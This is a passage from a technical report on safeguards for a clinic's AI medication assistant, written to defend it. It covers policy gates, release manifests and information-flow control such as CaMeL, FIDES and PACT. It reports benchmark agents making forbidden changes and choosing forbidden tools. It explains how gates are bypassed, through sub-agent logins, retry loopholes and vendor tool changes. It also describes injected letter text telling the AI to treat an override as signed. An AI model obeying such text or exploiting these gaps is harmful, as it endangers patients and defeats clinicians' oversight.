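A tool can also change after the clinic has approved it. Suppose a vendor's tool drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign, and the clinic exempts it from the gate because a draft has no effect by itself. The vendor later changes the tool to submit routine orders directly and updates the description that the model reads. The tool's name stays the same, so the exemption still applies. The model then starts using the tool to submit routine orders, and the gate doesn't check them.

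### A second path to the order system

The clinic's own assistant can acquire a gap like this through an ordinary upgrade.

1. The assistant has one tool for placing orders. The gate runs inside that tool and blocks ibuprofen for the patient on warfarin with an eGFR of 24.
2. The clinic adds a vendor's sub-agent that books physiotherapy and orders simple remedies. It has its own login for the FHIR server.
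3. The nurse asks for help with the sore knee, and the assistant delegates the whole request to the sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent books physiotherapy and posts an order for ibuprofen. The FHIR server accepts the order because the login is valid. The gate never runs, so its log has no entry for the order.

The clinic's usual tests could easily miss this.

| Test before release | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
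| Give the gate this patient's data and an ibuprofen order | Pass | The rule itself still works |
| Place the same order through the assistant's original tool | Pass | That tool still contains the gate |
| Make the nurse's request to the complete system five times | Pass or fail | The order escapes only if the assistant delegates it |
| Search for any path to the order system without a gate | Fail | The sub-agent can post orders directly |

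If the assistant delegates such a request 10% of the time, five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The path test finds it every time because it checks what each component can do, regardless of what the model does in a given run.

The test treats the system as a graph, in which an arrow runs from one component to another if the first has permission to call the second. It deletes the gate and follows the arrows from every component that a model controls. If it can still reach the order system, some path avoids the gate, and the release stops. Before the upgrade, deleting the gate left no path from the assistant to the FHIR server, but after the upgrade the test finds one through the sub-agent.

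The search is easy, but its result is reliable only if the arrows are accurate. Developers should generate the arrows from the server's list of logins and the network's access rules, because an architecture diagram shows what people meant to build. They can confirm the result in a copy of the system with invented patients by using every login to order ibuprofen for someone on warfarin. The server should reject each attempt. It should also accept a harmless order sent through the gate, because a server that is down would reject everything.

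The simplest repair is to take away the sub-agent's login and make it send orders through the gate.

A path test would not have caught the VA's fault, because those orders did go through the safety check. To catch it, testers also need to test whether data passes between the systems, by entering warfarin in one, ordering ibuprofen in the other and confirming that the check blocks the order.

### A signed manifest and a gradual release

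Test results apply only to the version the developers tested. A manifest helps ensure that the clinic runs that version. It lists the exact model, prompt, tool descriptions, policy rules, router settings and checks in a release, with a digital fingerprint for every file. When the tests pass, a named person signs the manifest, as with an approved guideline page. The orchestration checks the release against the manifest at start-up and whenever it loads a tool description, and rejects anything that has changed.

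This would stop the edited prompt and the judge that someone forgot to turn back on. It would also stop the tool with a new description if that tool runs from files the clinic holds. If the vendor runs the tool on its own server, the tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same, so the path test should treat any outside tool with write access as able to place orders.

The clinic can't fingerprint a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers, so it has to request a dated version and trust the vendor to supply it. If the vendor retires that version, the clinic must test and sign a new one.

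A clinic that runs an open model can fingerprint the file, but this only proves that the file is the one the clinic approved. Goh and colleagues warn that someone can tamper with an open model without changing its benchmark scores, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. They recommend that hospital security teams trace where a model came from and test it for such behaviour before it is used.

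A manifest also slows useful changes. Staff can no longer fix a prompt the same afternoon unless someone reruns the tests and signs the result. A clinic that stays with an old model misses improvements such as better resistance to prompt injection. The clinic needs a fast route for urgent changes, such as a new drug warning. That route should still include the path test, since a computer can run it in seconds.

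Some faults appear only with real patients, so a clinic should release a new version gradually. It can first run the new version on real requests without showing the answers or placing the orders, and compare the results with those of the current version. It can then move a few staff to the new version. Goh and colleagues similarly recommend starting with clearly limited functions.

Small trials can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 300 requests will include no cases. Even when a fault is found, somebody has to be willing to stop the release. A VA safety team identified problems at the first hospital with the new EHR in 2021, according to Case, but VA leaders then installed it at four more medical centres.

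### What failing closed costs

For orders, failing closed is usually the right default. If the gate can't read the eGFR, it should hold the ibuprofen so a doctor can look at the patient and decide. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI likewise tells developers to block an action if the review times out.

The share of tasks affected depends on how often checks fail. Tasks in PhysicianBench took 27 tool calls on average. If the gate checks every call and times out on 1% of them at random, about 24% of tasks will hit at least one timeout (1 − 0.99²⁷). One retry per call would reduce this to about 0.3%. But real timeouts tend to cluster during outages, when the retry will probably fail too.

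In April 2026, the developers of the ZOL assistant changed one of its safety checks from failing open to failing closed. They expected and accepted a small number of wrong refusals during outages. This drawback is minor for a search assistant, because a patient who gets no answer can phone the hospital.

The harm can be much greater in an emergency. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, includes an account of a patient who needed urgent care while "five people stare at the screen", waiting minutes for the record to load. Across all the incidents, the consequences physicians described ranged from none to death. These were failures of record systems, not of safety checks, but a doctor waiting for a blocked tool is in much the same position.

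A clinic should therefore decide separately for each function what happens when a check fails, because holding an order for ibuprofen does little harm but holding an alert about black stools could be fatal. If the output check times out on an emergency alert, the system should send the alert anyway, preferably in fixed wording that needs no check. The ZOL assistant handles emergencies in a similar way. It recognises signs such as chest pain using fixed rules, with a small classifier where these are not enough, and ordinary code then displays a prepared message directing the user to emergency services.

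Staff also need a way to work without the tool, and that manual process needs its own safety check. After the VA discovered its fault, it told staff at the older hospitals to replace the automatic checks with multi-step manual ones for patients who had received care under the new system. Case doubted that pharmacists and frontline staff could stay that vigilant. A clinic can reduce the burden by keeping an interaction checker that does not share a server or drug database with the assistant, and by having staff practise with it before an outage.

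## What does a rule check in front of every action guarantee?

A misleading letter, an outdated guideline page or a new version of the model can lead the clinic's assistant to propose ibuprofen for the patient on warfarin. A policy gate can block the order in all three cases because its decision does not depend on why the model proposed the order. But the guarantee is narrow and holds only under conditions the clinic has to maintain.

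### From a proposed order to a decision

Suppose the model proposes a week of ibuprofen for the sore knee.

1. The orchestration sends the proposed call to the gate instead of the FHIR server. The gate treats the whole call as a request, including any field that claims a doctor has approved it.
2. The gate identifies the user from the nurse's login and the patient from the record she has open. If the call names another patient, the gate blocks it.
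3. The gate reads the facts it needs from the EHR: the current medication list, the latest eGFR with its date, and any signed override. It ignores what the model wrote about them.
4. The gate evaluates the rule.
5. It permits the order, blocks it or escalates it to a doctor, and returns the reason to the assistant.
6. If it permits the order, it sends it to the FHIR server with its own login.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that works in much this way, with some useful added precautions. A user's confirmation can be used only once, and it applies only to one exact action and to the database as it stood when the user confirmed. In the clinic, an override for three days of ibuprofen would not cover a two-week course, or the same three days after the patient's eGFR had fallen further.

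The gate also records each permitted action before the tool runs. If the server's reply then gets lost, the agent cannot simply repeat the action, so a timeout would not leave the patient with two prescriptions.

### The guarantee

Let *a* be a proposed action, *s* the trusted state (the facts that the gate has read for itself) and *P* the policy. The guarantee is:

*a* runs only if *P*(*a*, *s*) = permit

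A rule check in front of every action limits which actions run, but it does not guarantee that a permitted action is wise or that the assistant will finish its task. The limit holds even if the check blocks every action. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on the AgentDyn benchmark, and two of them stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks.

In Sankar and colleagues' system, *P* returns "permit" exactly when four things are true:

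(some permit rule applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred)

An action that no permit rule covers is therefore blocked by default. The warfarin rule would be one of the requirements.

The policies are written in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them, with a computer checking each proof. Sankar and colleagues proved that for every possible history of events, the gate's code permits an action exactly when the formal meaning of the policy allows it. This rules out a class of programming errors, such as treating "and" as "or". But every proof would still succeed if someone typed 20 instead of 30 as the eGFR threshold, because the proofs don't check that the policy is what the clinic intended.

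### Four conditions

A sub-agent with its own login to the FHIR server would break complete mediation. A gate can also break it if it stops checking. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that rejects a forbidden change at most twice and then lets the next attempt through unchecked, so that the agent cannot get stuck. A model that kept retrying its ibuprofen order would get it through on the third attempt. The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested on airline bookings let actions through if they crash, which avoids false blocks in an experiment but would void the guarantee in a clinic.

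Only the gate should hold credentials that can change the record. Otherwise, any general-purpose tool may be able to change it while bypassing the gate. In one set of tests, Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped 2,728 general shell commands (text commands to the operating system) because it could not determine what they would do. A medication assistant does not need a shell, so the clinic can leave it out. The credentials that identify users also matter, because anyone who can forge a doctor's login can obtain a doctor's permissions.

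The rules have to be correct. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the airline baggage check was right only 5% of the time. Both were ordinary code, so the baggage check applied its faulty rule consistently.

The state also has to be correct. At the VA, drug checks ran on the wrong drug numbers for more than two years, and no proof about the rule would have helped. The state is less trustworthy when a model supplies part of it. Zhang and colleagues' gate makes its final decision with fixed code, but a language model supplies some of the facts, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source. The model's answer can still be wrong, although restricting it to a short list of options limits the damage.

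Sankar and colleagues had a similar problem with consent. In their tests, a model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, and an audit found incorrect confirmations, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. This is another reason for the clinic's gate to look up the doctor's signature itself.

### The warfarin rule when the eGFR is missing

The clinic's rule blocks an order when all four of these conditions hold:

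NSAID(*a*) ∧ warfarin(*s*) ∧ eGFR(*s*) < 30 ∧ no valid override(*a*, *s*)

In some programming languages, comparing a missing number with 30 gives "false". The third condition is then not met, so the rule does not apply and the gate lets the action through by accident.

Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing or malformed data as an error rather than as "false". Their gate permits an action only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error, so missing data cannot lead the gate to permit an action, however the rule is worded.

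For the clinic, sensible decisions might look like this:

| What the gate finds | Decision on ibuprofen |
|---|---|
| Warfarin, eGFR 24, no override | Block |
| Warfarin, eGFR 24, signed override for this order | Permit |
| Warfarin, no eGFR or one that is too old | Escalate to a doctor |
| Medication list unavailable | Escalate to a doctor |
| No warfarin, no eGFR | Permit |
| Warfarin, eGFR 41 | Permit |

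If warfarin is not on the medication list, the rule cannot apply, whatever the eGFR is. A stricter gate could still require a kidney test, but many healthy adults with a sore knee will not have a recent one, and doctors would soon tire of the escalations. The lenient gate, however, depends entirely on the medication list being correct.

The last row should concern a pharmacist because NSAIDs also raise the risk of bleeding in warfarin patients with better kidney function, and the clinic's rule covers only patients with an eGFR below 30. The patient may still bleed even though the gate enforced the rule perfectly. How a clinic derives better rules from its guidelines is a separate problem.

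When the gate escalates, it should report which fact is missing. The assistant can then propose a blood test, which goes through the gate like any other order.

### Hiding tools from the model

A gate can also act before the model proposes an action, by hiding the tools the model may not use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built such a gate for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call tools. A proxy (a program that sits between the model and the tools) shows the model only the tools its role permits. The proxy checks the role again at each call, in case the model names a tool it was never shown.

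Uppala wrote 200 business tasks in which the most relevant tool was forbidden. In some, the user falsely claimed senior authority. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No restriction | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

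The zero rates follow from the design, since a model cannot select a tool that is not on its list. The prompt results are more informative, because even an explicit list of permitted tools never brought the rate to zero. They probably overstate the danger in normal use, though, because the tasks were adversarial, the models had to choose some tool, and all three models are small.

Uppala also ran 140 ordinary requests in which the models could choose freely. Compared with the prompt, the proxy raised the success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama and lowered it from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen. The proxy did not deny any permitted call, so these changes came from the models reacting to a different list of tools. The median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine.

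This approach works well for limiting scope, such as keeping a medication assistant away from billing tools. It cannot enforce the warfarin rule, because the assistant needs the same ordering tool for paracetamol. To enforce that rule, the gate has to check the drug and the patient.

### A gate that raised task success

Reddy and colleagues found that blocking actions can make an assistant more useful. With their four airline checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a replication with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

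The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. If the model cancels a booking it should have left alone, the task fails permanently. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the database stays intact and the model can try something else. In the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one call, GPT-4o mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

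In one task especially relevant to the clinic, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. Without the gate, the models handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts. With it, they did so in all 16, because the gate checked the booking record. If the clinic's own medication list is right, a gate could in much the same way catch the discharge letter that wrongly reports that an anticoagulant was stopped.

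Some of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies each block, since the model can use it to correct its plan. Reddy and colleagues also tested the checks on the same tasks throughout, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. The model does not always recover after a block. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept triggering the same block and failed all five attempts.

### LeanGuard

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark from which Reddy and colleagues also took their airline tasks. Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes across 28 of 1,390 runs without the gate, and none with it.

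The zero again follows from the definition, because the same rules determine both what is forbidden and what the gate stops. The 33 is more informative. It is a minimum, because nobody could check afterwards whether customers had consented to each change.

The gate stopped 1,702 calls across the guarded runs, but most of them probably would not have caused harm. For instance, 534 had no permit rule. Nearly all of these were attempts by telecom agents to use tools on the customer's own phone, and no such invalid call changed anything in the unguarded runs. The number of blocked actions a vendor advertises is therefore weak evidence of safety.

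The gate looked less effective when an LLM judge compared the runs with the benchmark's full written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% of runs with the gate and its explanations. The remaining cases were either the judge's mistakes or violations of requirements that nobody had put into the code.

Blocking seems to reduce task success less when refusals come with an explanation. Task success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when the gate only refused, and 70.9% when it also gave the violated rule and a hint. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% could be due to chance. Even with explanations, the models later completed only 9.1% of the actions that the gate had denied, though many of those actions should never have gone ahead.

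Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a small change that would make a blocked call permissible. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong value, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method. A clinic should be wary of copying this, because replacing ibuprofen with the nearest permitted painkiller is a prescribing decision.

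### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the assistant's plan as well as its actions. The model first writes a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". A program then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the model gets a description of the problem and can revise the plan up to eight times. Because the model may still depart from its plan, a monitor checks every call before it runs.

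He et al. tested four models on 207 airline, retail and file-handling tasks, and the models committed no violations with Soteria. The best result with any other guardrail they tried was 93% of tasks without a violation. They report that task success with Soteria averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative, but they count a task as successful only if the model finishes it without a violation.

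The results are more mixed when all completed tasks are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64.0% of the airline tasks without guardrails and 88.0% with Soteria. On the file-handling tasks, its completion rate fell from 30.2% without guardrails to 18.6% with Soteria.

Testing the parts separately shows that the monitor enforces the policy. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unchecked plan, 10 with a checked plan, and 12 when the planner could also reuse prepared sub-plans. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero. The plan mainly helps the model find a permitted way to finish. Planning raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the system makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

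### Why the studies disagree about cost

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, found a far larger drop in task success. They compared five levels of strictness in 225 runs of simulated software tasks. With no enforcement, the system blocked none of the unsafe calls they had inserted, and 35.6% of tasks succeeded (16 of 45 runs). At the strictest level, it blocked 68.1% of the unsafe calls, but only 6.7% of tasks succeeded (3 of 45).

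| Study and setting | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| He and colleagues, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Sankar and colleagues, τ²-bench, with explanations | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| Sigdel and Baral, software tasks, strictest level | 35.6% | 6.7% |

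The main reason is probably that Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of calls without a language model, so nothing could respond to a refusal by trying another route. In the other studies, a model could look up a missing fact, ask the user for confirmation or change its plan after a block. Sigdel and Baral's figure is closer to the effect of blocking a rigid script, such as a nightly job that renews prescriptions.

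A gate also helps more when the model often breaks rules and the tools do not block violations themselves. Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked something in a third of GPT-4o mini's runs, whereas only 2% of Sankar and colleagues' unguarded runs contained a forbidden change that they could identify. Many of the retail tools already check their own conditions, and there the gates only lowered the success rate. In a small retail test by Reddy and colleagues, it fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a mistake in their code. In Sankar and colleagues' retail tasks, it fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations.

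The rules also have to fit the work. When Zhang and colleagues ran AgentDyn tasks under rules developed for a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the task success rate dropped to 10.0%. A hospital that installs a ready-made set of rules unchanged risks a similar result.

### The evidence from medicine

Almost all of these numbers come from airline bookings, shops, phone companies, office work and software. The medical results come from Sankar and colleagues, who tested the gate in a simulated hospital that Chen and colleagues built. These results are hard to interpret because the success rate on ordinary medical tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3% with the gate.

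This happened because the session had no authority to change anything. The gate blocked the patient's registration, and most later steps failed because they needed a registered patient. The test therefore shows how badly a gate with the wrong permissions can disrupt medical work, but it doesn't estimate how much a well-configured gate would disrupt it. About a fifth of the guarded medical runs also have no score, mostly because the benchmark's judge could not process them.

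Xiang and colleagues introduced GuardAgent in 2024 as an earlier attempt to enforce rules in health care. It used a second model to turn written requirements into checking code and run it while the main agent worked. Its healthcare benchmark tested access control, or whether a user's role allowed access to the requested patient data. The benchmark is useful for assessing decisions about who may read a record, but it doesn't test clinical decisions such as whether ibuprofen is safe for a patient.

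GuardAgent's weakness, as He and colleagues point out, is that a model writes new checks while the system is in use and can get them wrong. Models also help draft the rules in LeanGuard and Soteria, but people review those rules before anyone uses either system.

The benchmarks cannot show a clinic how often a gate would wrongly hold a real prescription, how often the eGFR would be missing, or whether a nurse would respond to a block by ordering the drug by hand. The simulated airline's database is also correct by design, whereas a real medication list may omit a drug the patient bought at a pharmacy or include one she stopped taking last month.

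### Advice, sequences and omissions

A gate that checks an agent's actions does not check the advice in its replies. In Sankar and colleagues' medical tests, 132 attacks still succeeded with the gate in place, and none of them involved a permitted change to the record. In 127 of them, the gate had permitted no tool call, so the harm was entirely in the reply. When the user was the attacker, the attempt to make the agent ignore an allergy still succeeded in 19 of 72 scored runs.

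A permitted order can contain advice, just as a message to a patient can. For example, the assistant could order paracetamol and write in the free-text instructions that ibuprofen works too, unless the clinic allows only standard coded instructions or sends the text to an output check.

Permitted actions can be harmful in combination. Suppose the assistant orders paracetamol tablets on Monday and a cold remedy that contains paracetamol on Tuesday. Each order is within the daily limit, but together they exceed it. A gate that checks one order at a time would permit both.

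A gate can catch this if its rules cover the history. LeanGuard's policy language can require that something happened earlier or immediately before, or that a condition has held since a certain event. It can also restrict a rule to one user, conversation or record. The clinic could use the history to add up the paracetamol from all current orders.

Someone still has to anticipate which combinations of actions to forbid. The telecom policy in Sankar and colleagues' tests capped the total extra data a customer could receive, but the coded version left that cap out. The gate therefore had no rule to stop a series of top-ups that together exceeded the cap.

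Omissions, such as a missed emergency alert, need a different kind of rule, and Soteria can handle some of them. One of its rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that the plan includes this step and, at the end of the task, looks for required steps that the agent hasn't completed. A clinic could similarly prevent the assistant from closing a conversation about possible bleeding until it has alerted a doctor.

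That rule works only if the gate can detect that the nurse reported black stools. If the report exists only in the conversation, a model has to recognise it and may fail. A fixed question about bleeding, like those Utah's AI policy office proposed for Doctronic, would give the gate a recorded answer to check.

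## How can a system limit what untrusted data may influence?

A policy gate blocks ibuprofen for the patient on warfarin because the clinic wrote a rule about NSAIDs. But nobody can write a rule for everything a discharge letter might influence. The letter could lead the assistant to choose a different permitted painkiller or send the patient's record to an address in the letter, and the NSAID rule would block neither action.

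Information-flow control limits what untrusted data may influence by tracking where data came from. The system labels each piece of data and carries the labels through every computation. It refuses an action if the values that decide it come from sources below the required level of trust. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places several recent defences for LLM agents in a tradition that goes back to Denning's 1976 work.

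### Labels and how they combine

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from and how much the clinic trusts it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of trust. Constants set by the system's owners rank highest, followed by the user's instructions, then tool results, then external content such as web pages. In the clinic, the letter from another hospital would count as external content.

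When a computation combines two pieces of data, *a* and *b*, the labels combine as follows:

trust(result) = min(trust(*a*), trust(*b*))

sources(result) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

A result is therefore only as trusted as its least trusted input. If the model summarises the clinic's medication list together with the outside letter, the summary gets the letter's level of trust and lists both sources. Translating or rewording the letter doesn't raise its level.

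Labels can protect privacy in a similar way. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label data with a list of who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with what the tool requires. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 99% of these checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The code doesn't have to recognise an attack, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker as long as the labels are right.

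### How labels spread

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its answer. The cautious approach is to give everything the model writes the trust level of the least trusted text it has read. Once the model has read an outside letter, even an unrelated order for paracetamol counts as untrusted.

This rule would block much clinical work. Tasks in PhysicianBench average 27 tool calls. If each result in a task of that length had an independent 5% chance of containing outside text, about 75% of such tasks would include some (1 − 0.95²⁷), and the system would refuse every order the assistant proposed after reading it.

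Costa and colleagues tested label checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks, with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. A GPT-4o agent completed 93.3% of the workplace-chat tasks without the checks and 20.0% with them.

A clinic can avoid much of this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. It can also let someone check a particular fact and then raise its trust level.

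### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It separates planning from reading, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call and what to do with the results.
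2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores each tool result in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. If the program needs to make sense of a text, it passes the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each variable depends on and who may receive it. It checks these labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, against the security policy before each tool call.

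This guarantees that tool calls can only follow paths already in the program. If the program contains no step that emails the record, a sentence in the letter cannot add one. The letter can still influence which existing branch runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. It can also cause the quarantined model to return a false summary.

The guarantee depends on the request and the tool descriptions being genuine, because the planning model reads both directly.

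Planning without seeing the data is also harder. The model has to write code for results whose format it can only learn from the documentation, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output. This is easier in a clinic because FHIR already standardises many of the formats.

CaMeL seems to reduce success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on teams of agents in AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which would still be a substantial loss for a clinic.

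### FIDES: hide only what would lower trust

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model see trusted results and choose one step at a time. The system hides a value in a variable only if reading it would lower the trust level of the conversation. In the clinic, the model could read the medication list and react to it, but it would see the letter only as a variable name.

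The planning model can pass that variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planning model can also read the variable itself, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, label policy | FIDES, label policy |
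|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the lost work, except on travel tasks. The travel policy allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so FIDES gained nothing from hiding data in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

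Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without a policy and none on any agent with one. This result is less reassuring for a clinic because they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A clinic doesn't have a list of attacks to work from and has to guess which fields outsiders can write to.

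They also discounted some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions. That is reasonable in a study of who controls the tools, but in medicine the altered text could be the summary a doctor reads before signing a prescription.

Designs from 2026 relax the separation further. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent can use tools freely until it reads untrusted data, after which the labels restrict its calls. A clinic's sub-agent could look up laboratory results freely before opening the letter. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that decides most cases by the data's origin and sends only 3.1% of actions to an LLM judge. This gives the judge fewer chances to be misled, but the ambiguous cases it receives may well be the most important.

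### A separate trust level for each argument

An outside letter may be a suitable source for one part of a tool call but not for another. Fan and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a summary of a web page to the user's boss. The page has to supply the text of the email, but it must not determine the recipient.

The PACT system gives each argument of a tool a role, such as content, target, command or credential, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. It tracks the origin of each value through every step. In a controlled test, removing this tracking reduced the share of attacks PACT stopped from 100% to 80%, because untrusted data could pass through an intermediate tool and then appear trusted.

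Fan and colleagues compared PACT with FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 19.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 59.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 48.5% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.8% | 55.7% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

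In the paper's table, CaMeL and PACT stopped every attack, but in its text PACT stopped only 96.3% on the first two models. Either way, the security comparison is weak because there were only 27 attack goals, and the reported rates imply that attackers reached only one to three of them with no defence.

PACT's lead over the other systems may also be partly an artefact of the comparison, because the versions tested were probably not equally well configured. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES and CaMeL as judging each tool call as a whole. But Costa and colleagues say that FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted message text, and Peters-Gill and colleagues say that CaMeL's policies also examine the arguments. Some attacks got past FIDES in Fan and colleagues' runs, but Costa and colleagues found no genuinely successful attacks with their policies switched on.

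Separate trust levels are a sound idea, but someone has to assign the roles. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic method gave 87.1% of arguments the right role and 77.4% of values the right origin. For a medication assistant with a few tools that can change the record, staff should assign the roles by hand.

### The letter and the ibuprofen order

For the clinic's ordering tool, the rules might look like this:

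| Part of the order | Permitted source | What the outside letter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The record the nurse has open | Nothing |
| Drug and dose | The clinic's approved list | Nothing |
| Warfarin status and eGFR | The clinic's medication list and laboratory | Nothing until a clinician confirms it |
| Override | The signature service | Nothing |
| History for the doctor | Any source, with its label visible | Supply a quotation |

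Suppose the nurse asks for something to treat the sore knee. The planning model writes a program that reads the medication list and the eGFR, then picks a painkiller from the list approved for patients with those values. The program also has the quarantined model copy any passages in the letter about painkillers or anticoagulants, and attaches them to the order as a quotation.

If the letter instructs AI software to treat the override as signed, the quarantined model may return the words "override signed". Those words go into the quotation, because the override field accepts a value only from the signature service. If the letter says "anticoagulant stopped", that sentence also goes into the quotation, and the order is still for paracetamol.

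Code can confirm that each quoted passage appears word for word in the letter, which keeps made-up history out of the quarantined model's quotes. The model can still leave out the sentence about a bleed last year. The nurse may also read "anticoagulant stopped", believe it and order ibuprofen by hand, so the screen should show that the statement came from outside the clinic and that the clinic's own list still shows the anticoagulant as current.

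The clinic could sensibly make one exception and let outside data make the system more cautious, but never less. If the letter mentions warfarin and the clinic's list doesn't, the gate can hold the ibuprofen until a doctor has looked into it. An attacker could abuse this to block useful drugs, and ordinary letters would cause some needless delays. Those risks are probably acceptable for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

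### When the next step depends on what the letter says

Discharge letters contain many legitimate instructions. A hospital may ask the clinic to repeat a kidney test in two weeks or to stop a diuretic. A planner that writes its plan before anyone has read the letter cannot include those steps unless it guesses them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed plans are too rigid for such work. Their gate checks each action separately, so the agent can change its plan after reading. However, the gate relies on a language model to label untrusted values.

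Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data, and found that they do in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks and about 43% of banking and chat tasks. Nobody seems to have counted clinical tasks this way, but the share would surely be high for handling a day's incoming letters. In banking, the policy blocked many tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is much like what a clinic does with a discharge letter.

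One partial solution is to ask the quarantined model a closed question. It must choose from a fixed list, such as "repeat a blood test", "book an appointment", "change a drug" or "none of these". The software rejects any other output, so the answer cannot carry a new instruction. The program has a branch for each choice. For example, it can let the blood test go ahead but send a change of drug to a doctor. Costa and colleagues describe this mechanism but left it out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed it.

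They suggest that a policy might accept a yes-or-no answer for consequential actions, since untrusted text can then influence only one bit. In medicine, one bit can be enough to cause harm. If the question is "Has the patient stopped taking warfarin?", a false "yes" removes the contraindication. A clinic should therefore base what an answer may do on the consequences, letting an answer from the letter trigger a test or a phone call but not approve a drug.

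### Who may raise the trust of a fact

Some outside statements are true and important, so the clinic needs a way to accept them. For example, a pharmacist might phone the patient, check the dispensing records and confirm that she no longer takes warfarin. The system can then record this as a new fact, list the pharmacist as an additional source and give the fact a higher level of trust.

Such an approval could cover too much. PACT limits the approval with a certificate that states which requirement the check satisfied, who or what performed the check, which arguments it covers and how much trust it confers. The original source stays on the label. The pharmacist's confirmation would apply to the warfarin entry but would not make the letter's suggested dose of ibuprofen trustworthy.

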